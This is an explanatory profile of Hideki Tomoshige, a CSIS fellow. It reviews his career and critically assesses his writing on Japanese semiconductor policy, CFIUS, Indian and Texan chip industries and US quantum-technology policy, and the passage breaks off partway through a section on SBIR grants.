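# Hideki Tomoshige: career and work on technology policy at CSIS

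## Who is Hideki Tomoshige, and how did he come to CSIS?

Hideki Tomoshige is a Japanese policy researcher in Washington who writes about technology and industrial policy. He is a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy research institute, in its Renewing American Innovation (RAI) program, which covers US innovation and industrial policy. As of October 24, 2026, CSIS listed his subjects as quantum technology, semiconductors, regional innovation hubs and other science and technology policy. Quantum technology includes computers, sensors and communication links that use quantum states of matter. An innovation hub is a place where an industry's companies, universities, laboratories and suppliers are close together.

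As an intern at CSIS in 2022, Tomoshige wrote two blog posts explaining Japan's semiconductor policy to American readers. By 2026 he was publishing mostly on the quantum industry, usually with a co-author, and Japan no longer appeared in his titles.

### Education and work in Japan

Tomoshige has a bachelor's degree in law from Keio University in Tokyo. He also has a master's degree from the School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS), a graduate school of Johns Hopkins University in Washington, where he studied international economics and American foreign policy. Before he joined RAI, he researched cybersecurity and economic security for a member of the Diet, Japan's parliament. Economic security policy protects a country's supply chains, technology and industry from disruption or foreign pressure. CSIS does not name the member or give years for the degrees or the Diet job.

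In May 2021, more than 100 members of Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party formed a caucus on semiconductor policy, and a year later the Diet passed the Economic Security Promotion Act. Tomoshige recounts both events in his second post for CSIS, *Japanese Semiconductor Industrial Policymaking in the Twenty-First Century*, and describes which politicians lead the caucus and which ministries send budget requests to the Diet. He may have learned such details while working in a Diet office, though the post does not mention his time there.

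CSIS says Tomoshige held the Diet job "before joining RAI", which could mean before his 2022 internship or before a later staff job. It is also unclear when he studied for his master's degree. Interning at a Washington institute while studying at SAIS would be ordinary, but neither of his blog posts mentions a degree course.

The Org's *Hideki Tomoshige*, a profile on a website that collects company organization charts, lists him as a visiting researcher at the Center for Rule-making Strategies at Tama University in Tokyo and as a Young Leader at Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute in Honolulu. It also lists internships, including one in investment banking. The Org is the only source for these items, as CSIS's biography doesn't mention them. The Young Leaders program is a network rather than a job. According to Pacific Forum's *Young Leaders Program*, it has more than 1,000 current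 members from 56 countries, who get access to the institute's conferences and events.

### From intern to fellow

Author notes at the end of Tomoshige's first post, *Japan's Semiconductor Industrial Policy from the 1970s to Today*, and its sequel identify him as an intern with what was then CSIS's Renewing American Innovation Project. He wrote both posts between August 2022 and February 2023, probably in late 2022. In the first, he describes US policymakers working to implement the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes American chip plants and which President Biden signed in August 2022. In the sequel, which opens by referring to the first post, he writes that a Japanese decision due by February 11, 2023 is still to come.

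The next firm date is almost three years later, on July 15, 2025, when CSIS published *Progress Toward Practical Areas of Quantum Technology*, a commentary by Tomoshige and Phillip Singerman. Its closing note lists Tomoshige as an associate fellow. He had become a fellow by January 29, 2026, according to the note in *Understanding China's Quest for Quantum Advancement*.

Tomoshige was probably a research associate before he became an associate fellow. This is a guess based on his profile on The Org, the only place that title appears, and the profile doesn't say what year he held it. The profile lists him as both a fellow and a research associate, and says he is still studying for the master's degree that CSIS records as complete. It seems to combine a new job title with an older biography. The research associate title is plausible, since RAI has at least one other research associate on its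 staff. If the older biography is accurate, he held that role while he was a SAIS student, and would have done part of his master's degree after the internship.

### CSIS and its programs

CSIS dates from 1962. *The Power of Innovation* (Kennedy, 2026), a CSIS report on China's high-tech drive, describes the institute as a bipartisan nonprofit led by John J. Hamre. CSIS takes no policy positions, and a notice under each of Tomoshige's two blog posts attributes all views and conclusions to the author alone. His recommendations are therefore not CSIS policy, nor are his colleagues' recommendations in their own papers evidence of what he thinks.

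RAI is one of seven programs in the institute's department for economic security and technology. On its *Renewing American Innovation* page in November 2026, CSIS described the program's aim as strengthening national and economic security through rapid innovation, and cited semiconductors, quantum technology, pharmaceuticals and biotechnology as examples of important fields. An earlier version of the page described a more domestic goal of keeping the United States a leading innovator while giving all Americans a stake in the innovation economy. The newer wording is closer to Tomoshige's background, since economic security was one of his subjects in the Diet.

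The program publishes long reports, shorter commentaries, podcasts, a blog called Perspectives on Innovation and a biweekly data newsletter called Innovation Lightbulb. Tomoshige has written for all of them. RAI also holds events, and several of its regional reports came out months after an event on the same part of the country. CSIS held an event on the Mountain West's quantum industry in April 2025, and the report on Colorado appeared in February 2026. The report on Chicago came out less than six months after a September 2025 event on the Midwest. Tomoshige's Texas report came out a little over five months after an April 2026 Texas event on advanced chip packaging. Judging by the dates, RAI seems to gather local companies and officials before writing its regional reports, although CSIS does not describe the reports that way.

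RAI is reviewing the US position in quantum technology at the request of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, according to a note under both the July 2025 commentary and the China report. The Quantum Economic Development Consortium, an industry group, is cooperating in the review. This helps explain why Tomoshige, who started with Japanese chip policy, now writes so much about quantum computers. The request is also relevant to the papers that follow, several of which are about what the federal government should do for the quantum industry.

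Tomoshige's program, RAI, is easy to confuse with two others at CSIS. The Wadhwani AI Center is in the same department as RAI but is a separate program on artificial intelligence. The Japan Chair, which CSIS groups with its regional programs, works on Japanese foreign policy and the alliance with the United States. Each year it invites Japanese experts to Washington as short-term visiting scholars, who publish papers on themes such as the future of relations between Japan and China, according to CSIS's *Strategic Japan*. Tomoshige is on the staff of RAI, though his nationality and first two posts might suggest the Japan Chair. RAI is about American innovation and deals with Japan mainly as a partner in technology. Its quantum series included an event on cooperation between Japan and the United States in October 2025, and it scheduled another event, on the two countries' semiconductor partnership,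 for November 16, 2026.

### Co-authors

Phillip Singerman, a non-resident senior adviser with RAI, is Tomoshige's most frequent co-author. They wrote six papers together between July 2025 and March 2026. Sujai Shivakumar is a senior fellow and the director of RAI, and previously directed the Innovation Policy Forum at the National Academies, according to The Org's *Sujai Shivakumar*. Shruti Sharma, RAI's program manager and a research associate there, wrote with Tomoshige about connecting quantum computers to supercomputers. Jeffrey D. Bean wrote a report on India's semiconductor industry with Shivakumar and Tomoshige, dated April 15, 2026, on CSIS's *Sujai Shivakumar* page. Bailey Crane co-wrote the report on Texas, the newest of Tomoshige's papers in CSIS's *America's Semiconductor Edge* series.

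Tomoshige has done so much joint work that it is hard to say which ideas are his own, and CSIS does not state who wrote which part. The China report lists two authors, Tomoshige first, but thanks a former intern, Yutong Deng, on behalf of "the author", in the singular. He may therefore have done most of the writing, but the evidence is weak. The safest guide to his own views is the four pieces he signed alone: the two posts from 2022, a newsletter on the National Science Foundation, and a commentary on buildings and utilities for quantum computers.

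### Publications, 2022 to 2026

The table lists his known CSIS publications without their subtitles. Dates from 2025 on come from his CSIS staff biography and two program lists, *Renewing American Innovation* and *The Quantum Opportunity*. The dates of the two blog posts are estimates based on their contents.

| Date | Title | Form | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Japan's Semiconductor Industrial Policy from the 1970s to Today | Blog post | None |
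| Late 2022 | Japanese Semiconductor Industrial Policymaking in the Twenty-First Century | Blog post | None |
| July 15, 2025 | Progress Toward Practical Areas of Quantum Technology | Commentary, podcast | Singerman |
| January 29, 2026 | Understanding China's Quest for Quantum Advancement | Report | Singerman |
| February 20, 2026 | A National Asset | Report on Colorado's quantum industry | Shivakumar, Charles Wessner, Thomas Howell, Singerman, Giulio Busulini |
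| March 9, 2026 | Pioneering Quantum-Supercomputing Integration | Commentary | Sharma |
| March 16, 2026 | Chicago's Emerging Quantum Innovation Cluster | Report | Not named individually |
| March 16, 2026 | Government as a Demand Creator for the Quantum Industry | Commentary, podcast | Singerman |
| March 16, 2026 | Investing in National Assets for Quantum Commercialization | Commentary, podcast | Singerman |
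| March 30, 2026 | Leveraging SBIR for Quantum Commercialization and Supply Chain Growth | Report | Singerman |
| April 15, 2026 | Expanding India's Role in the International Semiconductor Ecosystem | Report | Shivakumar, Bean |
| April 27, 2026 | NSF's Key Role in Economic and National Security | Newsletter | None |
| September 10, 2026 | Building Quantum-Ready Infrastructure | Commentary | None |
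| October 7, 2026 | Moving the Texas Semiconductor Ecosystem to the Next Level | Report | Crane |

SBIR in the March 30 title stands for Small Business Innovation Research, a federal program that funds research by small companies. NSF is the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research.

CSIS includes the Chicago report among Tomoshige's work, but the byline is just "CSIS Scholars". *The Quantum Opportunity* also credits the Colorado report to "CSIS Scholars", and the RAI program page lists six authors for that report. Tomoshige is therefore probably one of several people who wrote the Chicago report.

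Counting each work once over the whole period, Tomoshige has nine works at CSIS on quantum technology, four on semiconductors and one on the National Science Foundation. His ten newest entries there in October 2026 lean slightly more toward quantum technology, with seven on that subject, two on semiconductors and one on the National Science Foundation, because five of them were posted on March 16 and two of those five are podcast versions of commentaries. None of the ten has Japan or artificial intelligence in its title. Both of his reports since April 2026 have been about semiconductors.

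Tomoshige's quantum work also seems to have started late. CSIS's *Quantum* page lists the institute's output on the subject back to January 2025, when a CSIS commission on US quantum leadership published its report. Tomoshige did not co-write that report, and his name first appears on the page with the July 2025 commentary.

The table lists nothing between the two 2022 posts and that commentary, and it is almost certainly incomplete there. According to his CSIS biography, he has written extensively about the legislative process around reform of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for national security risks, but no title in the table is about CFIUS. That writing may date from 2023 to mid-2025, or he may have published it outside CSIS. The gap covers the years in which he went from intern to associate fellow, and it isn't evidence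 that he wrote nothing during them.

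## What has he argued about semiconductors and foreign investment?

Tomoshige has made most of his solo arguments about semiconductors in his two posts from 2022. In the first he explains why Japan's chipmakers rose and then declined, and in the second he describes how the government was trying to revive them. Researchers were still citing the first post in 2026. He wrote his two chip reports from that year, on India and Texas, with others. His writing on foreign investment is much harder to trace.

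### Japan's rise and decline

In his first post for CSIS, Tomoshige starts with growing Japanese demand for consumer electronics and a government that wanted the country to lead in every part of the chip business. In 1976, the government and six companies set up the Super LSI Technology Research Association. (LSI, or large-scale integration, means putting thousands of transistors on one chip.) The rival companies ran a joint laboratory in Kanagawa, near Tokyo, that worked only on fundamental technology. Two other laboratories did applied research on design and devices in smaller groups, and makers of equipment and raw materials joined later. By 1988, Japanese companies had 51 percent of world chip sales.

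Tomoshige's first explanation for the decline is trade friction. American officials accused Japanese companies of dumping, or selling chips abroad at unfairly low prices, while keeping foreigners out of the market at home. Japan signed the US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement in 1986 because it feared losing access to American buyers. The agreement let the US government set minimum prices for chips sold in the United States and called for the foreign share of Japan's own market to rise from 10 to 20 percent. Tomoshige argues that these terms weakened Japanese companies abroad and at home, and let American, South Korean and other competitors take most of the world market.

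He also blames the companies' failure to specialize. They designed and manufactured their own chips, but by the late 1990s companies in most other countries were doing one or the other. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), founded in 1987, was the first pure foundry, a company that only makes chips designed by others.

The Japanese government anticipated the change and tried to push companies the same way. In 2001 it put more than $300 million into the Hinomaru Foundry, a plant for 11 companies to share. In December 2005 it asked Hitachi, Toshiba and Renesas to build joint plants, but the three judged the idea commercially unviable and dropped it the next year. Tomoshige attributes the resistance mostly to finances. Sales of digital products in Japan were stagnant, so companies had less to invest and did not want to give up any division that brought in revenue, even if specializing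 would have been more profitable.

His most interesting argument is that the joint projects helped the companies catch up by sharing technology, but also standardized what they knew, which made it hard for the industry to adapt when the market changed. He offers little evidence for this and names no product or process in which the companies became too alike. The timing also fits his argument poorly, because the 1976 association did its main work in four years, well before Japan's share of world sales passed half, while the later research projects he mentions took place during the decline. Similar technology may still have made it harder to adapt, but the companies also had the same integrated business model, and he does not separate the two effects.

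### Errors in the first post

Tomoshige's figure for Japan's share of world sales holds up. *Chips in Japan* (Negrine, Findlay and Armstrong, 2025), a paper for the Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry (RIETI) in Tokyo, also puts it at over 50 percent around 1988. Some of his other claims are doubtful or wrong.

He writes that research on chip-making equipment grew from 2 percent of Japan's total research and development spending at the start of the 1970s to 26 percent in 1977, citing a report from Ritsumeikan Business School. This can't be right as written, because it would mean that a country with large car, steel and chemical industries spent a quarter of its research and development money on chip-making equipment. The percentage probably refers to a much smaller total, such as spending on semiconductor research.

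He also credits the association with developing electron beam lithography, which draws circuit patterns with a beam of electrons. Engineers in the United States and Europe were experimenting with it in the 1960s, and Bell Labs had a practical machine by the mid-1970s. The association may have improved the equipment, but it did not invent the method. Tomoshige adds that ASML, Nikon and Canon later commercialized it. Those companies are known mainly for machines that print circuits with light, so he seems to have mixed up two technologies. Negrine and colleagues repeat the electron beam claim but cite Tomoshige for it, so their paper doesn't confirm it.

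Tomoshige's figure for public spending on the project is another problem. He says the government invested $300 million, while Negrine and colleagues report that most estimates are around $150 million for 1976 to 1979. He may have included what the companies paid. There is also some doubt about the 20 percent target for foreign chips. Akabane, a Chuo University economist, says in the 2026 working paper *Japan's Economic Security and the Semiconductor Industry* that the target became explicit only when the two countries revised the agreement in 1991.

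Later researchers have also cited the post for claims that aren't in it. Negrine and colleagues cite it for the claim that companies kept their best people out of joint projects, but Tomoshige doesn't discuss staffing. Akabane cites it for Japan's continued strength in equipment and materials after 2000, a point Tomoshige makes in his second post instead.

### What later research adds

Both later papers agree with Tomoshige that the 1986 agreement hurt Japanese companies and that these companies were slow to specialize. The main thing he leaves out is memory chips. Japan's dominance depended on dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. According to Negrine and colleagues, Japanese companies had about 80 percent of the world DRAM market in 1987.

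The memory chip market helps explain why the trade agreement did so much damage. Akabane writes that the price rules did not apply to Korean companies, so they could undercut Japanese ones. Demand was also moving from mainframes to personal computers, whose makers wanted cheap memory more than the high-quality memory that Japanese companies specialized in. Negrine and colleagues add that the yen rose sharply after a 1985 international currency agreement, making Japanese exports more expensive. Tomoshige writes that Korean companies gained market share but does not make clear how.

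The RIETI paper also has a different explanation for why Japan produced no TSMC. Japanese companies did make chips for outside designers, but they asked for details of the products, and customers feared the companies would copy their designs. TSMC's charter barred it from designing or selling chips under its own name, so customers had less to fear. If trust was the obstacle, the shared plants that the Japanese government promoted would probably have struggled to win foreign customers even if the companies had agreed to build them. Tomoshige's financial explanation may also be correct, but it covers only the companies' side of the problem.

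Negrine and colleagues make nearly the same argument as Tomoshige about the joint projects, that they helped at first but later reduced diversity. Neither they nor he gives an example. They are more cautious about the early benefits, since researchers disagree about how much the 1976 project contributed to Japan's success. Long-term bank credit, manufacturing skill and heavy demand from the telephone company NTT also helped. Akabane is more positive about the project and says companies cooperated on basic technology while competing on final products. He does not list standardization among the causes of decline.

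### Strategic autonomy and strategic indispensability

In his second post for CSIS, Tomoshige describes who makes Japan's chip policy. The ruling party's semiconductor caucus takes advice from executives and officials and makes recommendations to the government. Its chairman, Akira Amari, was calling for more than $100 billion of public and private investment over ten years. With that support, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) drew up a national chip strategy to secure funding. Other ministries also send the Diet budget requests every year, and Tomoshige expected them to ask for more because of the party's strong support.

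The party's recommendations aim for strategic autonomy and strategic indispensability. Autonomy means meeting Japan's security needs without depending too much on other countries. Indispensability means building up the parts of the supply chain in which Japan is strong or could become strong, so that other countries need Japan. Akabane traces both terms to a 2020 party paper and calls the first defensive and the second offensive.

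Tomoshige lists subsidies for chip plants under autonomy. Japan had more chip factories than any other country, but its logic chips, which process data, were no more advanced than 40 nanometers (smaller numbers mean newer generations). The government therefore offered up to $4.76 billion for a plant that TSMC was building in Kumamoto with Sony and Denso, and up to $929 million for a Kioxia plant in Mie. Tomoshige categorizes both as attracting overseas foundries, although Kioxia is a Japanese company that makes its own memory chips. He also lists minerals under autonomy, since China supplied 60 percent of Japan's rare earth imports. The Diet had changed the mining law, which made it possible to develop seabed deposits around Minamitori, a remote Pacific island.

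He puts materials and equipment under indispensability. Japanese companies already had a large share of the world market for these, and the government had subsidized 134 companies to produce more in Japan. He also includes about $420 million for research on 2-nanometer chips and advanced packaging (assembling chips into finished components), and about $500 million for power chips, which handle high voltages in products such as electric cars.

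By these figures, the two plants were to get about six times as much as the two research programs. Tomoshige doesn't give a total for the 134 companies, so a full comparison isn't possible, but the government was clearly willing to spend heavily where Japan was weak. He doesn't discuss whether that was wise. The post is mainly a guide for American officials who work with Japan, and he uses the Japanese government's categories without testing them.

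METI went on to approve six projects for the sake of autonomy, with grants of up to about ¥1.7 trillion ($11 billion), according to Institut Montaigne, a French think tank. Companies that take the money have to keep producing for more than a decade and help during shortages. Japan also broke with the past by inviting in a foreign manufacturer. Tomoshige's colleagues Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell write in CSIS's *Japan Seeks to Revitalize Its Semiconductor Industry* that Japan had long limited foreign investment and been reluctant to host large foreign-owned factories.

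### Kumamoto and Rapidus

Akabane reported in April 2026 that TSMC's first Kumamoto plant had been making 12- to 28-nanometer chips since late 2024, for cars, industrial equipment and consumer electronics. Plans for the second plant have become more ambitious. In December 2025, Negrine and colleagues expected it to make 6-nanometer chips by the end of 2027, while Akabane gives 2027 as the start of production for 3- and 4-nanometer chips. The RIETI paper also reports that weak demand and competition in older types of chip had slowed the expansion.

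Rapidus is a Japanese foundry in Hokkaido that plans to mass-produce 2-nanometer chips in 2027 with technology licensed from IBM. The government gave it ¥1.72 trillion between 2022 and 2025, about 40 percent more than the combined subsidies for the two Kumamoto plants. According to Akabane, Rapidus was still preparing a pilot line in April 2026 and had not disclosed specific target customers.

Akabane judges the two projects by who will use the chips. The Kumamoto project buys from Japanese suppliers and sells to Japanese industries that suffered in the 2020 shortage, so he thinks it can largely achieve strategic autonomy. Rapidus would sell mostly to American companies, because Japan has almost no industry that uses 2-nanometer chips, and it would depend on Dutch machines to make them. He concludes that Rapidus does little to secure Japan's own supply. The argument is convincing for the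 first Kumamoto plant but weaker for the second, since 3- and 4-nanometer chips also go mainly into products in which Japan is not strong, such as phones and AI servers.

Tomoshige had put research on 2-nanometer chips under indispensability, which may be the fairer test for Rapidus. Rapidus would still struggle to pass it, because customers can already go to TSMC or Samsung. By contrast, none of these chipmakers can do without ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines they use. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Semiconductor chokepoints define U.S.-China rivalry* (2026) recommends finding new uses for advanced chips and bringing them to market quickly, so that Japan could build new strengths around Rapidus. Akabane suggests chips for self-driving cars. Either plan depends on Japanese companies developing products that need the chips.

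### India and Texas

In Tomoshige's next known work on chips after 2022, *Expanding India's Role in the International Semiconductor Ecosystem*, Shivakumar, Tomoshige and Bean (2026) describe India as already strong in chip design, with many science and engineering graduates. With government support and foreign partners, it is moving into manufacturing, advanced packaging and the early-stage research that competitors can share. Because world production is concentrated in a few places, India could make supplies more secure for other countries too.

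The three authors say the main obstacles are gaps in infrastructure, complicated regulation and a shortage of suitable workers. India's progress will depend on how quickly it deals with them. If India succeeds, they expect it to import less, strengthen its electronics industry and play a larger part in the supply chains of allied countries. These benefits are close to the two Japanese goals that Tomoshige described in 2022, to depend less on others and to become more important to them, though the authors do not use those terms in their summary.

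The Indian government has similar ambitions but a different emphasis. NITI Aayog's *The Future of India's Semiconductor Industry* (2026), a roadmap from the government's policy think tank, describes a second phase of the national chip program, announced in the 2026 budget. Its priorities are advanced packaging, compound semiconductors (chips made from materials other than pure silicon), design infrastructure, long-term capital and stable institutions. Packaging is on both lists. Capital and institutions are needed to sustain the effort for decades, which was also difficult in Japan, where companies ran short of money to invest.

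Tomoshige's report on Texas covers a state where the semiconductor industry is already large. Texas exports more chips than any other state, according to *Texas’ bite of the microchip industry is growing thanks to public grants* (Cobler, 2026), and its legislature has put more than $1.5 billion into incentives since 2023. Senator John Cornyn of Texas told The Texas Tribune (2026) that more federal subsidies were unlikely any time soon given the national debt, but he expected the industry to keep growing because of AI and the government's need for chips made in the United States.

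The program for the April 2026 event that preceded the report, CSIS's *Advancing the Texas Advanced Packaging Ecosystem*, includes a panel on the federal role in keeping the United States ahead in semiconductors, with speakers from IBM and the defense company RTX. Another panel, on worker training, has speakers from Austin Community College, the equipment maker Applied Materials and the chip company SkyWater. The report therefore probably covers federal policy and training, but the program doesn't show what Tomoshige and Crane recommend.

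### Foreign investment and CFIUS

CSIS says Tomoshige has written about CFIUS reform but does not specify which reform. His list of CSIS publications includes no such paper, and searches for his name together with CFIUS found none elsewhere. There is therefore no basis for saying what he thinks about CFIUS or which changes he supports.

The committee reviews foreign purchases of American companies and some smaller investments. The Treasury Department chairs it, and other members include the Defense and Commerce departments. Companies usually notify it before they complete a deal. It then has 45 days to review the deal and, if it still has concerns, normally up to 45 more to investigate. It can clear the deal, negotiate conditions or refer it to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to block it.

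Congress has reformed the CFIUS process three times, the first time largely because of Japan. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), CFIUS began under executive orders, and Congress wrote its reviews into law in 1988, when Japanese companies were buying American defense suppliers. One deal that caused alarm was the attempt by Fujitsu, a member of the 1976 research association, to buy the American chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, according to Pacific Forum's *PacNet 23* (2025). The review therefore came out of the same rivalry as the trade agreement in Tomoshige's first post. In 2007, after a company from the United Arab Emirates tried to buy operations at six American ports, Congress gave the committee itself a basis in law.

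The third reform, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018, mainly responded to Chinese investment in advanced technology. It extended reviews to some investments that don't give the buyer control, and to certain land purchases. In *David Hanke Testimony*, Hanke (2021) told a congressional commission on China how the bill passed. It had sponsors from both parties, and its drafters consulted widely with companies and others involved in reviews. Large business groups backed the final version partly because Congress paired it with a separate law on export controls.

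Another reform may follow. In early 2026 the Treasury asked for comments on a "known investor" program and on ways to streamline reviews. In its *Comments to the US Treasury Department Regarding the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, calls on Congress to pass a new law that is tougher on China. Japanese investors have reason to follow the debate. Before President Biden stopped Japan's Nippon Steel from buying US Steel in January 2025, nearly all the buyers in deals that presidents had blocked were based in China, according to Pacific Forum. President Trump allowed the purchase five months later, with conditions.

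## What does he recommend for quantum technology?

Tomoshige thinks the US government should do more for the quantum industry than pay for research. In three papers from March 2026, he and Phillip Singerman argue that private investors will not spend enough to turn laboratory results into products. They want federal agencies to buy quantum equipment early, maintain facilities that companies can share, and give more small-business grants to suppliers. They explain in detail how each proposal would work but rarely estimate the cost.

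### What the technology does

In their July 2025 commentary for CSIS, Tomoshige and Singerman describe three main uses of quantum technology. Quantum computers calculate with qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. They could solve some problems in chemistry, logistics and finance that ordinary computers can't, but heat and other disturbances cause errors. Making 1,000 reliable qubits generally takes tens of thousands of physical ones, and nobody knows which type of hardware will work best. Quantum sensors use this sensitivity to disturbances to measure time, gravity and magnetic fields very precisely. Some are already used in mineral exploration, while others still perform badly on moving vehicles. Quantum communication sends information in the states of particles of light. Its simplest form, quantum key distribution, lets two parties share an encryption key and detect anyone who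 intercepts it. Companies have sold it for more than 20 years, but networks that connect quantum computers are probably less advanced than the computers themselves.

### How far ahead is China?

The competitive reason for spending more comes from Tomoshige and Singerman's January 2026 CSIS study of China. They review China's work in computing, communication, sensing, materials and quantum AI, but rarely compare Chinese figures with American ones.

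They find China strongest in quantum communication. China launched the first quantum satellite in 2016, and its fiber network now extends more than 12,000 kilometers, which they call the largest in the world. The head of China Telecom's quantum subsidiary says its key distribution services have more than 5.5 million users. In *Vying for Quantum Supremacy*, a staff paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Federici (2025) agrees that China leads. But the network, Federici adds, depends on relay stations that decrypt and re-encrypt each key, so an intruder at a relay could get the keys.

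Much of China's lead is in quantum key distribution, which the US National Security Agency advises against using for national security systems. The agency prefers new encryption algorithms that run on existing equipment. Tomoshige and Singerman had reported that preference in July 2025, but in the China study they treat the network as a strategic advantage without discussing the agency's position.

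The two countries are closer in computing. Tomoshige and Singerman write that two Chinese machines, with 504 and 105 qubits, reportedly rival those of IBM and Google, though no third party has verified this. Federici also lists American hardware with more qubits, including a 1,121-qubit IBM chip and a 1,180-qubit computer from Atom Computing. Qubit counts are a poor measure of quality, but the China study does not mention that the largest American machines have more than twice as many qubits as the largest Chinese one.

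The study also wrongly describes Jiuzhang, one of China's best-known quantum computers, as a trapped-ion machine, which would use electrically charged atoms as qubits. Jiuzhang is photonic, meaning that it computes with light, as Federici correctly reports. Because of the mistake, the study's passage on photonic and trapped-ion computers has no photonic example.

Tomoshige and Singerman's judgment that China is building its own supply chain is plausible, but their evidence is thin. They cite a co-founder of Origin Quantum, who said Chinese suppliers had developed 80 percent of the company's Wukong computer. Federici finds that Chinese quantum computers still rely heavily on imported cooling, optical and control components. Both could be right, since the other 20 percent may include the parts that are hardest to replace. China has long imported the refrigerators that superconducting computers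 need, and the plan to mass-produce them at home had only been announced when the study came out.

Tomoshige and Singerman call China a leading country in commercializing components for quantum sensing, including lasers that cost a third as much as some foreign ones. Federici considers the United States the frontrunner in sensing and writes that China's sensors are mostly still in the laboratory. The disagreement is partly about what to count, because a country can sell good lasers without having a finished sensor that works in a submarine. Tomoshige and Singerman find Chinese research limited in only one area, joining quantum computers to supercomputers.

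China's spending is also hard to compare with America's. Tomoshige and Singerman describe a national venture fund of nearly 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion), with at least 70 percent for young companies, but the fund also covers AI, hydrogen energy and other fields. In a later paper they put China's public investment in quantum technology at an estimated $15.3 billion and America's at $3.8 billion, yet they also give a figure of about $5 billion for US federal quantum research from 2019 to 2024 alone. China may well be spending more, but these figures are too inconsistent to show that it spends four times as much.

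### Government as an early buyer

In CSIS's *Government as a Demand Creator for the Quantum Industry*, Tomoshige and Singerman blame the lack of private investment on uncertain demand. A quantum computer costs tens of millions of dollars to build. The Canadian government estimates that a quantum sensor usually takes three to five years and $5 million to $10 million to get from concept to prototype. Investors hold back because they don't know whether anyone will buy the result, so suppliers never get enough orders to lower their prices.

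As evidence, they note that private investors put $2.6 billion into quantum technology in 2024, which was 2.4 percent of the $109 billion that went to AI in the United States. Two weeks later, in the paper on small-business grants, they wrote that AI had received about 109 times as much as quantum technology, which would mean quantum investment of only $1 billion. One figure may be for the whole world and the other for the United States, but they don't explain the difference. Neither figure shows that quantum investment is too small, because investors may be right to spend less on a technology whose main product does not yet work at scale. Tomoshige and Singerman also report that private funding, which fell by half from 2022 to 2023, had recovered strongly by 2025.

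Their model for government buying is Operation Warp Speed, the US program for Covid-19 vaccines. The government agreed to buy 455 million doses at a set price before clinical trials ended, so manufacturers could build production lines during testing.

For quantum computers, Tomoshige and Singerman would build on an existing program at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon. The program is testing whether any type of quantum computer can be worth more than it costs by 2033. A company can get up to $1 million for a six-month study of its concept, up to $15 million for a year's work on a development plan, and up to $300 million for up to three years of testing. Success does not bring customers, so Tomoshige and Singerman want agencies that buy quantum products and services to favor companies that meet DARPA's standards. The contracts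 would also set a deadline for moving into the commercial market.

This differs from the vaccine program in two ways. Vaccine makers received orders before their trials ended, while quantum companies would receive them after passing the tests, when much of the technical risk was over. The government also knew roughly how many people needed a vaccine, but there is no similar figure for quantum computers. Another of their proposals is closer to the vaccine program, because the Energy Department would promise to buy computing time on machines that companies had not yet finished.

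The case for buying sensors is stronger. Some types are nearly ready, and the military has a clear use for them in navigating where an enemy is jamming GPS. Tomoshige and Singerman propose multiyear, fixed-price contracts with milestones for the prototype, the pilot and mass production. If a sensor failed at the prototype stage, the government would have lost relatively little. Health, homeland security and geological agencies are already trying out quantum sensors and could become buyers too.

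As supporting measures, they recommend that agencies make more use of contracts exempt from the usual procurement rules, so that a successful prototype could go into production quickly. They also want the Pentagon to expand its loan programs, one of which offers approved venture capital funds up to $175 million. Finally, they recommend that agencies publish what they plan to buy, how much and when, which would cost almost nothing and give investors some of the certainty they lack.

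Tomoshige and Singerman themselves raise the most serious objection to government buying, which is that if agencies bought only one type of quantum computer, they could suppress others that might turn out better. They suggest developing several types at once. This would lower the risk of a bad choice, but with a fixed budget, each company would get a smaller promise of orders, and that promise is what should attract investors. An order for one type would also do little to help the others because, as Federici explains, they use largely separate hardware, software and expertise. Tomoshige and Singerman do not propose a total budget, so it is impossible to tell whether the orders would be large enough.

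Their goals are also in some tension. They consider it an advantage that paying for results can "force companies to converge their efforts around government needs". But a company that designs its products for the Pentagon may struggle to sell them to a bank or a drug maker by the deadline in its contract. In 2022, Tomoshige argued that Japan's joint chip projects made companies too similar to adapt when the market changed. He does not discuss whether one dominant buyer could have the same effect.

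### Shared facilities

In CSIS's *Investing in National Assets for Quantum Commercialization*, Tomoshige and Singerman argue that the federal government should pay for shared testbeds, where companies try out parts together, and shared foundries. They want these facilities connected in a national network, so that a startup in any region could use the one that suits it. Most quantum companies can't afford their own. Testing a cryogenic system can take six to twelve months, and making a chip that works with light can take three.

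They oppose one-time grants because they want the funding to last, and they cite the National Science Foundation's supercomputer centers of the 1980s, where the hardware quickly became obsolete and needed constant upgrades. For the same reason, they call for testbeds and foundries to have the status of national critical infrastructure. That status might not help much, since in US policy it mainly concerns protection from attacks and failures. Regular appropriations from Congress would matter more.

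Existing government laboratories also need repairs. Many buildings at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) date from the 1950s and 1960s, and in 2020 an old steam pipe caused an explosion at its headquarters. The Commerce Department's inspector general found that building problems were reducing researchers' productivity by up to 40 percent. In 2022, a congressional subcommittee chairman put the Defense Department's backlog of investment in research facilities at more than $5.7 billion. Neither figure is specific to quantum research, and Tomoshige and Singerman acknowledge that there is no public estimate of what the quantum facilities need. Their largest proposal therefore has no cost estimate, and they sensibly ask Congress and the agencies to assess the facilities before paying for new construction.

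They are more specific about smaller projects, supporting a federal advisory committee's suggestion of $1 million to $5 million for small investments in research infrastructure and $5 million to $25 million for medium-sized ones. They cite John Clarke's laboratory at Berkeley as an example of what a small team can do. A professor, a postdoctoral researcher and a student did the work there in the 1980s that led to the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics. They also mention JILA, a joint institute of NIST and the University of Colorado, where four Nobel laureates have done research. These examples are good arguments for basic science but weaker evidence that a testbed would get products to market faster, and the commentary has no example of a company that succeeded because of one.

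### Grants for small suppliers

The third tool is SBIR, the federal research program for small companies. Any federal agency that spends at least $100 million a year on outside research must reserve 3.2 percent of that money for the program. Companies get a first award to test whether an idea is feasible and a second to build a prototype, without giving up any shares. The third phase is commercialization, and other federal money, such as procurement contracts, can pay for it.

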